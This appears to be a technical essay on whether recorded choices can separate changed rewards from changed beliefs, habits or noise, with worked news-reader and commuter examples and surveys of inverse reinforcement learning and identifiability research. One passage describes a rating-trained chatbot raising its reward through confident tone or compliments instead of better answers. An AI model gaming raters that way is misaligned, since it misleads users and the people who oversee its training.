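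Robert Pollak raises a more technical objection, which applies when past consumption shapes present wants. Even after a person's choices have settled, there may be no single utility function that describes them and can serve as the person's real preferences. *Habit formation and long-run utility functions* gives a counterexample to a conjecture about the existence of such a function and shows that, for one family of demand functions, it exists only under special conditions. So even if someone fitting a reward waits until the behaviour stops changing, the settled choices may not maximize anything.

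In *Endogenous Preferences*, Samuel Bowles (1998) reviews evidence that markets, firms and other institutions shape what people value, and objects to treating tastes as something people bring with them to the market. If institutions do shape values, he argues, economists can neither predict the effects of a new policy nor coherently evaluate it while holding preferences fixed, because the policy may change the preferences they are using to judge it. In one experiment he cites, Paul Breer and Edwin Locke gave people different sets of tasks for less than four hours and found changes in their values about matters that had not come up in the tasks, including how the individual should relate to society. Bowles acknowledges that few of the effects he lists have enough support to convince a confirmed sceptic.

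Bowles also distinguishes a change in preferences from a change in behaviour. A new disposition counts as a preference only if it explains what people do in situations other than the one that produced it. A worker who obeys the rules because the foreman is watching has responded to an incentive, but if he goes on to value obedience at home and in politics, where there is no foreman, he has acquired a preference. This criterion is good for ruling out mere incentives but weaker against Stigler and Becker, since a trained ear for music also carries over from one concert hall to the next, and they would call that capital rather than a change in preferences.

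Franz Dietrich and Christian List's *Where Do Preferences Come From?* (2013) describes a way preferences can change that doesn't depend on prices or skill. In its model, a person's preferences depend on which properties of the options motivate her, and they change when other properties become salient. The commuter may have known the accident figures for years and stop cycling only after a friend is knocked down. She has learned nothing new about the odds, but danger now counts in her choice. Like the consumption capital account, the model explains the change by holding something more basic fixed, in this case her ranking of combinations of properties.

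### The economist and the reward learner

Like Stigler and Becker, people who fit reward functions use the convention of stable tastes to pick one of several explanations that fit the recorded choices. But Stigler and Becker adopted it to force a search for the price, skill or information that had changed, and reward modeling has generally not kept up that search. A record of only clips and labels, like the one Christiano and colleagues kept, contains no prices or skills to examine, so a shift in judgments ends up in the error term.

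Economists and reward learners also use the inferred utility function differently. If an economist assumes that advertising changed a price when it actually changed tastes, the sales forecast may be just as good. A learner tries to maximize the function it infers, so that function has to describe what is good for the person as well as predict what the person will do. Stigler and Becker gave their heroin user a fixed utility function, revealed by his purchases, to predict the effect of a tax. A system that adopted the same function as its objective would be rewarded for getting him heroin.

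The learner's position is also much closer to that of the firm in the advertising model than to the economist's. Let x be the quality of an answer and g the amount of quality that a rater perceives per unit of the real thing. A system trained on ratings receives a reward of g × x. Raising g by 10% increases the reward as much as raising x by 10%, so training will favour whichever is easier. Stigler and Becker's firm has to pay for each unit of advertising, but a chatbot can raise g with a confident tone or a compliment, which takes only a few more words.

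How much a system can shape a person's values depends on their relationship. Bowles observes that a grocer and a customer who hardly know each other have little opportunity to shape each other's values, while a firm that employs people for life has the motive and the means to shape theirs. A contractor who rates one-second clips for an afternoon is more like the grocer's customer, while someone who talks to the same assistant every day for a year is more like the lifelong employee.

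Economists influence the people they study. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* notes that, on Becker and Murphy's theory, governments should regulate addictive goods only because of the harm users do to others. A legislature that followed this advice would change how many people smoke. But economists' advice affects smokers only if a legislature acts on it, and nobody adjusts the economists to get more favorable choices from smokers. By contrast, when developers train a system on ratings of its own answers, they change the system so that people will rate it more highly. If its answers create new tastes, a model with a fixed reward will treat them as tastes people had all along.

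## Four ways to explain the same shift in choices

Suppose a news app offers a user two sources, A and B, each time she opens it. She picks A in 20 of 100 choices in the first month and in 80 of 100 in the second. Nothing else in the app's records differs between the two months, so this is a choice shift.

Under the softmax rule with a temperature of 1, A's worth minus B's worth equals the logarithm of the odds that she picks A. This gap is log(20/80) = −1.39 in the first month and log(80/20) = +1.39 in the second. Any explanation that produces these two gaps fits the data equally well.

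On the reward explanation, she came to value A more, which changed the gap directly. On the belief explanation, her reward function stayed the same, but she changed her mind about whether A is a good source. Suppose A is worth 2 more to her than B if it is good and 2 less if it is bad. If p is the probability she gives to A being good, the gap is 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2, and p rose from 0.15 to 0.85. On the state explanation, she has always preferred what she is used to. Let k be the strength of her habit of reading A, from 0 (no habit) to 1 (a strong habit). The gap is then −1.39 + 2.77k, and k rose from 0 to 1. On the noise explanation, A and B are worth the same to her, and she picks between them at random with equal probability.

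| Explanation | What changed | Predicted share of A | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Gap, from −1.39 to +1.39 | 20%, then 80% | −100.1 |
| Belief | Probability that A is good, from 0.15 to 0.85 | 20%, then 80% | −100.1 |
| State | Habit k, from 0 to 1 | 20%, then 80% | −100.1 |
| Noise | Nothing | 50%, then 50% | −138.6 |

The data are strong evidence against the noise explanation. The likelihood-ratio statistic, which is twice the difference in log-likelihood, is about 77. If the gap were the same in both months, the statistic would exceed 3.84 one time in twenty and would reach 77 less than once in 10¹⁷ times.

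The reward, belief and state explanations fit her choices equally well because they give the same probability to every sequence of choices she could have made. Each also has two adjustable numbers, so the usual penalties for complexity don't separate them. Information from outside the choices sometimes can. If a survey showed that A was worth only 1 to her if good and −1 if bad, the gap could never exceed 1, so no belief about A could raise her share above 73%.

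### Changed beliefs

Most methods use a person's choices to infer what she wants, given the facts. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) jointly infer what she wants and what she thinks the facts are. Their model describes a person by a utility function, initial beliefs, a way of discounting the future and a noise level, and computes how probable each combination of these is, given what she did.

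In one example, a diner takes a roundabout route to a vegetarian cafe, past a noodle shop that is closed. If he was confident the noodle shop was open, the route makes sense only if he badly wanted noodles. If he knew it was closed, the route is no evidence of how much he likes noodles. The same route therefore supports very different utility functions, depending on what he believed. He may also have taken it to avoid the donut shop on the direct route.

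That last possibility comes from hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over short delays and slowly over long ones. Someone who discounts this way takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. A diner who foresees that he would give in at the donut shop takes a longer route to the cafe to avoid it. One who falsely believes he will resist sets off for the cafe, passes the donut shop and goes in.

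Evans and colleagues then gave the model three episodes in which a diner ate donuts twice and went to the cafe once, by the long route. Although he chose donuts more often, the model put the probability that he prefers the cafe at 0.59, because the detour looks like an effort to resist temptation. Without hyperbolic discounting, the model inferred that he prefers donuts and could explain the detour only as noise. Of 50 people shown the same episodes, 54% said he preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points. This is weak support for the model, since the interval includes an even split and the test compares the model with people's guesses, not with anyone's actual preferences.

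A person can also be wrong about her own tastes. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2018), in *Preference Discovery*, assume that true tastes never change but that people learn them only by trying things. One of the three researchers had avoided celeriac for years, expecting it to taste bad, then tried it and liked it. Her shopping records would show a shift in her choices even though her reward function had not changed.

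In their theory, such reversals should die out with experience, but some tastes will stay undiscovered because trying something new means giving up the chance to have something one already likes. They tested this online with 646 people who spent a budget on invented fruits over 10 or 20 rounds. Each fruit had a fixed cash value between 50 and 80 points, but participants saw only a rough guess at that value until they bought one unit. "Bread" was always available and had a known value of 65 points.

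After the first five rounds, choice reversals became less common by about 0.6 percentage points a round. Among people who played 20 rounds, 97% bought nothing new in the last one, although only half had tried every fruit. Their starting guesses were right on average, but by the end they undervalued the fruits by about 2 points, because they bought the fruits they overrated and learned their mistake but didn't buy the ones they underrated. So a long run of stable choices doesn't show that someone has found the fruit she likes best, since she may have stopped trying new ones.

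The experiment shows that fixed tastes plus learning can produce reversals that fade, but not that people's actual tastes are fixed, because the experimenters set the cash values. In Delaney and colleagues' design, one purchase reveals a fruit's value. If one article from A were as informative, the news reader would have learned A's value after about five choices, and A's share of her choices would have jumped within days. Twenty visits to A in a month without such a jump suggest that she learned more slowly or that she learned about A from another source.

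### Inferring the reward of someone who is still learning

If people are still learning, their early choices are poor evidence of what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines how much an observer can infer by watching a person improve, assuming the person has one fixed reward function. The person receives a reward after each action and adjusts. The observer sees the actions but not the rewards, and must repeatedly guess the reward function. The paper gives different results, with proofs, for two kinds of learner.

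A *no-regret* learner's average loss per choice, compared with the best policy in hindsight, shrinks to zero. The observer can find the learner's best option by assuming it is whatever she did last. With rewards scaled between 0 and 1 and no states, the observer's total regret from acting on that guess is at most 1 more than the learner's. With states, the observer uses the learner's last action in each state, and the difference in total regret is at most the number of states.

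The observer can't in general learn anything more from a no-regret learner. Suppose she picks A every time from the start. A might be worth 1 to her and B nothing, or both might be worth a half. She has no regret and behaves the same way in both cases, so on every round the observer's guess is wrong by a fixed amount in at least one of them. The total error therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds, whatever algorithm the observer uses.

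A softmax learner keeps choosing worse options some of the time, and an observer can learn about the rewards from those mistakes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the learner's reward estimates converge on the true rewards. The observer calculates how often she has chosen each option so far, then inverts the softmax formula to estimate the rewards. If the total error in the learner's estimates grows no faster than √T, where T is the number of choices, the observer's total error grows roughly like √(T log T). The observer's average error per choice therefore goes to zero, and the observer recovers the whole reward function up to a constant.

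| What the observer wants to recover | No-regret learner | Softmax learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best option | Guaranteed | Conjectured |
| The softmax probabilities implied by the true reward | Impossible in general | Conjectured |
| The full reward function | Impossible in general | Guaranteed |

Anyone who knows the full reward function also knows the best option, so the right-hand column looks odd. In the case without states, acting on an estimated reward loses at most twice the estimate's largest error, so the guarantee already proved implies some guarantee for the best option. The conjectured bound is sharper. The proved bound applies only once the learner has tried every option, and it becomes weak if she picks some option very rarely.

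If the news reader keeps choosing A 80% of the time, she is not a no-regret learner. With a true gap of 1.39, choosing B a fifth of the time loses her about 0.28 in reward per choice, indefinitely. If she is a softmax learner, an observer would need to watch her for a long time to estimate the gap accurately. After two months her overall share of A is 50%, which implies a gap of zero. If she stays at 80% for ten more months, the overall share reaches 75% and the estimated gap 1.10. After five years the estimate is 1.32, still slightly below 1.39 because the average still includes the first month.

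The observer also has to know the reader's noise level in advance. But the assumption that learning ends at the truth matters most for explaining choice shifts. It makes later choices better evidence than earlier ones, and in effect treats the first month's choices as made in ignorance. If inflated reviews moved the reader to 80%, the same procedure would converge just as smoothly on the reward function of someone who believes the reviews.

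### Habit, satiation and other missing parts of the state

The state explanation also keeps the reward function fixed, but attributes the shift to something missing from the description of the situation. The standard economic example is Becker and Murphy's smoker, whose state includes his stock of past smoking.

How the reader's choices change next depends on what drives the habit. In the version above, k might depend on how often the app has shown A. If habit instead comes only from her own behaviour, so that k is the share of her recent choices that went to A, the old equation can't keep her at 80%. At that share, k is 0.8 and the gap is only 0.83, which predicts a share of 70%. That lowers k again, and she drifts back to 50%. For her to stay at 20% in one month and 80% in the next, the gap has to be −2.31 + 4.62k. With those numbers both levels sustain themselves, and 50% is a tipping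 point between them. The likelihood is the same as before, but something must now have pushed her past 50%, perhaps a week in which A covered an election better. After that, the shift would continue without the push.

With satiation, unlike habit, the more someone has had of something lately, the less she wants it. The reader may have been tired of B by the end of the first month. This can also reproduce the 20% and 80%, but it predicts that heavy use of A will make her tired of A, so A's share of her choices should start falling *within* the second month. Under habit, it should hold or rise. The dates of the individual choices would show this difference, which monthly totals obscure.

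Researchers who study animals often count satiation as a change in reward. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) describes dynamic inverse reinforcement learning, a method by Ashwood and colleagues which assumes that fatigue, satiation and curiosity change an animal's goals over time. The method fits a small number of "goal maps", each of which gives a reward to every place the animal can go, and lets the weights on the maps vary smoothly. It predicted animal behaviour better than earlier methods. The 2023 paper's own method uses sudden switches between reward functions instead of smooth variation.

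A mouse that drinks its fill and loses interest in the water spout may still have the same values. An experimenter who recorded how much it had drunk could add that amount to the state and use one fixed reward function, in which water is worth more to a thirsty mouse. Without that record, the model has to represent the same behaviour as a falling weight on the water map. Both models can predict where the mouse goes next, but only the one with thirst in the state is much use for predicting what it does after a day without water, because the other doesn't link the weight to drinking.

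### Noise and the rationality coefficient

The noise explanation did badly above because it held the noise level constant. Many papers express that level through a rationality coefficient β, the inverse of the temperature. β multiplies the gap in worth, so a lower β means noisier choices. It could easily differ between months, since people get tired, distracted or bored.

A changing β can explain a large shift in choices. If the reader had gone from 20% to 45%, she might prefer B exactly as much as before but pay less attention, with β falling from 1 to about 0.14. But when the samples are large, a changing β can't explain a reversal of the majority choice, because a person who values B more still picks B at least half the time, however small β becomes. Here, the best fit with a fixed gap and a free β is 20% followed by 50%, which still gives a likelihood-ratio statistic of about 39.

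This assumes that the choices are independent of each other. If the reader opens the app in sessions and mostly sticks with her first pick in each one, a hundred choices might carry only as much information as five independent ones. Dividing the statistic of 77 by 20 gives about 3.9, which is barely above the conventional threshold, so an analyst should count sessions before ruling out noise.

Noise is also an alternative to every structured explanation in the same model. When Evans and colleagues gave high noise a lower prior probability, the probability that the diner preferred the cafe rose above 0.59. The less noise an analyst expects, the more biases and false beliefs they will find, so an independent estimate of the noise helps. Delaney and colleagues offer one for their setting, where people took a fruit they knew to be worth less than another available one in 21% of choices. Most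 of these mistakes lost them fewer than 10 points, but small differences were common anyway because the values were between 50 and 80.

Choices between two options reveal only the product of β and the reward gap, so a strong preference with a lot of noise looks the same as a weak preference with little noise. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that the reward parameters become identifiable when the data also include how long people take to answer. It uses these response times to infer a person's reward from a few recent examples, without retraining a reward model whenever preferences change.

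### Rewards that change over time

A method can also accept the reward explanation and let the reward function vary. But if the reward could differ at every choice, the method could fit all 200 choices perfectly by setting A's reward far above B's each time the reader picked A and far below it each time she picked B. It would then predict nothing about her later choices. This is an extreme case of Stigler and Becker's complaint about changing tastes. Every workable method therefore limits how the reward can change.

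The simplest limit is to update an estimate after each choice using a constant step size. The estimate of the gap starts at −1.39, and each update adds the step size multiplied by the difference between what happened (1 for A, 0 for B) and the predicted probability of A. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate would typically reach about 1.02 by the end of the second month, which predicts a 74% share for A. With a step size of 0.01, it would still predict 30%. The larger step size makes the estimate less accurate when nothing is changing, because the estimate wanders around the true gap with a standard deviation of about 0.22, compared with 0.07 for the smaller one. With step sizes that shrink over time, which are standard when the target is fixed, the estimate would eventually stop tracking changes in her choices.

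Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, analyses how well a more elaborate constant-step method tracks a reward that jumps at random between several versions. If the reward jumps about as fast as the estimate adapts, the estimate follows it. If the jumps are much slower, the problem is nearly one with a fixed reward. If they are much faster, the estimate settles on an average of the versions, which may never match the actual reward. These results hold in the limit of very small steps, and the data are noisy gradients, or noisy measurements of the direction in which a learner could increase its reward. Krishnamurthy is concerned with radar systems, and observers of people rarely get such rich data.

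Another option is to fit all periods together and penalise changes in the reward between them. *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (Cha, 2025) does this for organisations that allocate scarce resources, such as hospital beds, and whose priorities drift and sometimes jump. In the reader example, a penalty of λ for each unit of difference between the two monthly gaps gives fitted shares of (20 + λ)% and (80 − λ)%. With λ at 10, the fitted share moves from 30% to 70%. With λ at 30 or more, it doesn't change, which is the same result as assuming a fixed reward. The analyst can use the data to choose λ only by holding some choices back and checking the predictions against them.

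Cha also gives an online version that updates as decisions arrive. Its total loss relative to the moving target grows at most like √T × (1 + V), where V is the total distance the priorities have moved. The bound is useful only if V grows more slowly than √T, so it is not useful for priorities that keep moving at a steady pace. Cha also distinguishes uniqueness from stability. Exactly one set of priorities may explain each decision, yet a tiny error in the record may change that set enormously. Fitting each period separately can then give a path that jumps wildly, even though every fit is unique.

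A stricter limit is to allow as few reward changes as possible. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, first show why some such rule is necessary. When people plan ahead, one can assign any value to being in each state at each time, and a simple formula then gives a time-varying reward that makes the observed behaviour optimal, so infinitely many reward histories fit. Their algorithm picks one with the fewest switches. It works backwards from the last period, extending an interval for as long as a single constant reward can explain everything in it, then records a switch and begins a new interval. They prove that this greedy procedure finds the minimum number of switches and runs in polynomial time.

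For the reader's one-off choices, the algorithm finds one switch in the reward, between the months. When people plan ahead, their behaviour can change a lot without any switch. Someone with a month left on a subscription may stop saving articles for later because there is less time left to read them, and the algorithm can explain this with a constant reward. The explanation with the fewest switches is the simplest, but it may not be the true one. In a sparse record, a reader who changed her mind three times, twice returning to an earlier preference, would look like someone who changed it once.

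### Non-stationary preference optimization

Language model training needs a version of these methods because developers collect comparisons over long periods. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) points out that repeated measurements over time can show whether and how people's preferences change. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) adds a time index to the Bradley-Terry model, making the reward r(x, y, t), and adapts direct preference optimization to match. The method targets only the current reward. It weights a comparison made at time t by γ^(T − t − 1) in the training loss, where T is the present and γ is slightly below 1.

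If each of the reader's 200 choices counts as one time step, then at γ = 0.95 the weight of a choice halves about every 14 choices. The first month contributes under 1% of the total weight, and the fitted share is 79.6%. The weighting reduces the effective sample size to about 39 choices, so the standard error of the gap is about 0.40, compared with 0.25 for an analyst who knew the date of the change and used only the second month.

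Son and colleagues tested the method on the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2, using data in which they had made preferences drift. In one dataset, survey opinions moved gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Their method correctly predicted held-out preferences more than 60% of the time, compared with around 55% for ordinary direct preference optimization. In another dataset, the source of the labels switched from one reward model to another at a certain date. Their method's advantage reached 20 percentage points when the switch was recent and had flipped most labels, because ordinary training had mostly learned the old preferences. The two methods did equally well when there was no drift. Simply adding the time step to the prompt barely helped.

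They also prove that, for a simplified class of models, the loss from using the learned policy shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons. With standard methods and a fixed reward, it shrinks with the square root. If someone allows for drift when there is none, halving the loss therefore takes about sixteen times as much data instead of four.

These experiments created all their drift artificially by using a different reward function to produce the later labels. They therefore show that the method follows a changed reward when there is one, but not that real changes in labels have that cause. Son and colleagues list new information, a different mix of people and social influence among the reasons that preferences shift, and new information belongs to the belief explanation.

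Discounting old data moves the estimate towards 80% whether the reader came to value A, came to trust it or got used to it. That is a strength for predicting next week's choices. But a developer who then trains a system to maximize the estimate treats even a belief or a habit as something the reader values. If A's reputation is false, the system will keep giving her a source she would reject if she knew more.

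### Corrected information and a month without A

The three explanations that fit the original data equally well give different predictions for a third month if someone intervenes. Suppose A's reputation rested on an inflated accuracy rating. The app publishes the correct figure, the reader accepts it, and her probability that A is good falls back to 0.15. Alternatively, suppose the app drops A for a month, and her habit has faded completely by the time the app offers A again.

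| Explanation | Share of A after the correction | Share of A after a month without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 80% | 80% |
| Belief | 20% | 80% |
| State (habit) | 80% | 20% |

A few choices are enough to tell an 80% chance of picking A from a 20% chance. Each A she picks multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by four, and each B divides them by four. Eight As in ten choices favour 80% by 4,096 to 1, as long as the choices are independent.

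Intermediate results are harder to interpret. A share of 50% after the correction might mean that she believed only part of it, or that belief explains only part of the shift. A share of 80% might mean that she didn't believe it at all. The analyst should ask her before and after the correction how likely she thinks it is that A is good, rather than assume the correction worked. Likewise, a month's absence may leave half the habit in place, which would also produce a share of 50%.

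The interventions can also interfere with each other. If A vanishes without explanation, the reader may infer that something was wrong with it, and if she then picks it less often, the drop would reflect a new belief. And if her own choices reinforce the habit, with the tipping point described earlier, she would go on picking A at 80% after the app stopped promoting it, just as if her reward had changed. Only a real break from A would reveal the habit.

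Preference discovery is the hardest explanation to distinguish from a changed reward. If the reader tried A and correctly learned that she likes it, there is no false information to correct, and a month without A won't make her forget. Both interventions then give 80%, the same as for a changed reward. But Delaney and colleagues' theory also predicts that people underrate things they haven't tried. Getting the reader to sample several unfamiliar sources should therefore, on average, make her choose them more often, and the increase should last through a month's break. A change in how much she values A gives no reason to expect this.

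## What choice data can and cannot settle

Recording more choices of the same kind cannot distinguish between two explanations that give the same probability to every possible record. Economists say that data *identify* a quantity if an unlimited amount of data would leave only one possible value for it. The news reader's beliefs, habits and rewards explained the data equally well because an analyst could adjust each of them to match two monthly percentages. Richer records distinguish between some such explanations, but many remain indistinguishable, and which ones do depends on what the analyst assumes about the person.

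### Putting the date in the state

Suppose the commuter's tastes really do change, and let r_t(s, a) be what action a in state s is worth to her on day t. Now enlarge the state to include the date, and define

R((s, t), a) = r_t(s, a)

R has no time subscript, so it is a fixed reward. The transitions are unchanged, except that the date advances by one each day. Every Q value stays the same, and so does the probability of every choice. If her tastes depend on what has happened to her, her history can replace the date in the state.

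Researchers routinely include time or history in the state. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, count time among the observed state variables "in order to simplify the presentation". Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention that a simple model can cover people whose behaviour depends on their past if the state contains the whole history.

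Nobody can test whether a reward is fixed without first restricting what the state may contain. If the commuter's state is only the weather and the place of her bicycle, all forty mornings in her log are alike, and the fall from 18 rides to 8 is strong evidence that something outside the state changed. If the state includes the month, April and September are different states with separate rewards, so comparing them can't show that the reward changed. If it includes the date, a fixed reward can fit all forty mornings perfectly and predict nothing about the forty-first. The problem is worse if the state includes her history of choices, because forty choices between two options allow about 1.1 trillion histories and she lives through only one.

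The fixed-reward assumption restricts behavior only when states recur. Thirst recurs, so an experimenter can check whether an equally thirsty mouse makes the same choices again. If the state includes the date, it never recurs, and no such check is possible. Magnac and Thesmar treat stationarity as an additional restriction on the model, under which the current value of a choice is the same at two different times.

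### Reward shaping

The commuter's choices don't determine her reward, even if the state is restricted, the reward is fixed, she plans well, and the analyst knows the transitions, the discount factor and the noise level.

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Andrew Ng and colleagues proved that the best policy stays the same if γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is added to the reward whenever she moves from s to s′, where Φ is any function that gives a number to each state. This change is called potential-based shaping. Along any sequence of states, each day's +γΦ(s′) cancels against the next day's −Φ(s′) once both are discounted, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which she cannot affect. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change except multiplying the reward by a positive number can alter which policy is best.

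Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 when the bicycle is at the office and 0 when it is at home. Cycling in and taking the bus back then adds 9 to her reward. Riding the bicycle home the next day subtracts 10, which is 9 when discounted by one day, so the two changes cancel. One analyst could report that she loves leaving her bicycle at the office and another that she doesn't care, and both would predict the same rides.

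For people who follow the softmax rule, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward that fits. Choose any value function v at all. Then exactly one reward produces the observed policy π and makes v the person's true value function:

r(s, a) = σ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The proof is to substitute this reward into the equation for the value of a state and check that v is its only solution. Counting also shows that n numbers are left free, because n states and k actions give n × k rewards but only n × (k − 1) independent choice probabilities.

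Setting v to zero everywhere gives the reward σ log π(a | s), which fits any policy perfectly. Rawat and Rust call this the trivial estimator. It describes someone who likes each action according to how often she takes it and gains nothing from the future.

These rewards make different predictions when the transitions change. Suppose the commuter's employer starts returning bicycles to people's homes overnight. A fitted reward that adds 9 for cycling in and taking the bus back still adds it, but the offsetting penalty the next day no longer applies. At a temperature of 1, the model overstates the odds of that choice by a factor of e⁹, about 8,100.

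The same freedom can make a reward appear to change when it hasn't. If an analyst fits April and September separately with different choices of v, the two reward functions will differ even if her behaviour was identical. Rewards from different periods are comparable only if the analyst uses the same convention to fix the free numbers in both.

### Unknown patience and beliefs

Analysts rarely know how patient a person is or what she expects to happen. With two states and two actions, they would have to recover four rewards, four beliefs about transitions and a discount factor from two observed choice probabilities.

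John Rust showed in 1994 that dynamic discrete choice models are not identified in general, and Magnac and Thesmar worked out what an analyst must supply to identify them. The analyst needs the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, the utility of one reference action in every state, and the future value of taking that action. The data then determine a unique utility for every other action. If the analyst supplies different values, different utilities fit the same data equally well.

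Their proof shows how to compute the utilities. Given the distribution of the shocks, the analyst can infer from the choice probabilities how much more each action is worth in total than the reference action. Subtracting the part that comes from the future leaves the action's immediate advantage. Suppose cycling has a total advantage of 2 over the bus, and an undiscounted future advantage of 1.5. Its immediate advantage is 2 − 1.35 = 0.65 with a discount factor of 0.9, 1.25 with a discount factor of 0.5, and 2 with a discount factor of zero. For every discount factor, some set of utilities fits the choices, so an analyst can always describe a careful planner as someone who ignores the future.

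Magnac and Thesmar show that two assumptions common in economic models do not remove the ambiguity. One is that a particular choice, such as retirement, is final, and the other is that the problem ends on a known date.

Magnac and Thesmar also consider people who differ in ways the analyst can't see, which can look like changing tastes. Suppose half the subscribers to a service renew each month with probability 90% and the other half with probability 50%. In the first month 70% renew. The first group makes up a growing share of those who remain, so the renewal rate rises to 76% in the second month and 81% in the third. An analyst who modelled everyone as one average subscriber would infer that people came to like the service more, though nobody changed. With two hidden types, the data barely restrict the behaviour of one of them. Magnac and Thesmar can recover utilities only by assuming,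 among other things, that the types differ by a constant amount and that the difference later disappears.

### Unknown rationality

All of this assumes that people tend to choose what is better for them. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour, including every bias and mistake. Even an observer who knows the person's behaviour perfectly can't separate the reward from the planner, because any reward can produce any behaviour under some planner. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward and produce the observed behaviour regardless.

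A system that acts under this much uncertainty can go badly wrong. Suppose it has to choose between A and B for someone whose reward for each lies between −1 and 1. If it picks A when she values A at −1 and B at 1, the loss is 2, the largest possible. If it tosses a coin instead, the expected loss can still be 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that for any policy, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the largest possible.

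The obvious reply is to prefer simple explanations, and most of their paper is about why that fails. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any pair that explains the behaviour contains the behaviour, since running the planner on the reward produces it. A few more lines of code turn the behaviour into one of three absurd explanations:

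- She values nothing, and her planner simply outputs what she does.
- She gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does, and greedily maximizes it.
- She gets a reward of −1 for whatever she does, and always picks the worst option.

These explanations are therefore about as simple as any can be. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also hardly changes the length of the program. Someone who competently pursues what she wants is about as simple to describe as someone who wants the opposite and always fails to get it. The two would behave identically in every environment, so watching them in new situations doesn't help tell them apart.

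These results hold for programming languages in which such reversals are short to write, as they are in ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a *sensible* account of a human being is much more complex than the absurd ones. Their evidence is that a full account must include the size of each bias. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational. When Slovic and Tversky asked people about a puzzle in decision theory, they defended different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

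Most people would reject the three absurd explanations, but in doing so they would rely on assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. The softmax rule is one, because it rules out people who choose the worse option more often. It also decides cases where reasonable observers disagree. If a man who gave up smoking starts again, a softmax model will infer that he now values cigarettes more. He may say that he values them no more than before and gave in to temptation, which would explain the same choices.

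### People who learn from the same evidence

Bayes' rule specifies how a rational person should respond to evidence, but it rules out very few belief explanations if nobody records the evidence. To go from a 15% to an 85% probability that A is good, the news reader needs evidence that is about 32 times as likely if A is good as if it isn't, and she may well have seen such evidence.

Deb and Renou (2021), in *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning*, ask whether watching several people helps. In their basic model, people repeatedly choose between x and y, and the researcher sees only their choices. Which option is better depends on an unknown fact. Everyone sees the same evidence about it, so at any date they all assign the same probability to x being better. Each person chooses x when that probability is above a personal threshold, which reflects how much they mind each kind of mistake.

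Only a swap between two people can refute this model. Suppose Ann picks x and Ben picks y on Monday, and on Tuesday they swap. Ann's switch requires the shared probability to have fallen, but Ben's requires it to have risen. If no two people ever swap, then in any pair, one person chooses x whenever the other does. The researcher can then rank everyone by threshold and choose a probability for each date that falls between the thresholds of those who picked x and those who picked y. Finally, the researcher can posit evidence strong enough to move a Bayesian from each date's probability to the next.

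The last step works even if the underlying fact never changes. Any choices that the model can explain can therefore also be explained as people learning about an unchanging world, so choices can't show whether the world changed. They also can't show whether people used Bayes' rule, because we can justify any sequence of beliefs by inventing evidence for it. The model rules out only a pattern that requires two people, so one person's choices can't refute it.

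With two people, the model can separate preferences from beliefs. Deb and Renou give an example in which two employers decide whether to interview three men and three women after seeing the same applications:

| Applicant | Employer 1 | Employer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | Interview | Interview |
| Man 2 | Interview | Reject |
| Man 3 | Reject | Reject |
| Woman 1 | Reject | Reject |
| Woman 2 | Reject | Interview |
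| Woman 3 | Interview | Interview |

One employer accepts Man 2 and rejects Woman 2, while another does the reverse, so shared beliefs and a single threshold for each employer can't explain the table. No such reversal occurs between two men or between two women. Shared beliefs can explain the decisions if the employers apply different thresholds to men and women, which suggests taste-based discrimination.

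This conclusion holds only if the employers drew the same beliefs from the applications. If each employer can have private information, any record fits the model unless further restrictions are added. In a version where people agree on which way the evidence points but not on how strongly, only a swap between consecutive dates refutes the model, and even that is allowed if the underlying fact can change.

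The test also makes no allowance for mistaken choices. If two people both prefer x but each independently picks y by mistake 5% of the time, they have about a 98% chance of producing a swap within 100 shared choices. Before applying the test to human raters, an analyst should measure how often the raters contradict themselves on repeated questions.

### New environments and exclusion restrictions

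Different kinds of data leave different aspects of the reward function undetermined. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) sets out a general framework for analysing this ambiguity and explains why combining data sources reduces it.

A second environment can separate immediate rewards from future ones. Once the commuter's employer starts returning bicycles, the reward with the extra 9 predicts that she will almost always cycle in and take the bus back. If she doesn't, the analyst can discard that reward. Cao and colleagues prove a general version for an analyst who observes choices made under the same reward but with two sets of transitions or two discount factors. The ratio of the two choice probabilities for each action in each state gives one linear equation in the two unknown value functions. With n states and k actions, there are n × k equations and 2n unknowns. If the environments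 differ enough, at most one reward fits both, up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that they differ enough exactly when the matrix of the equations has rank 2n − 1.

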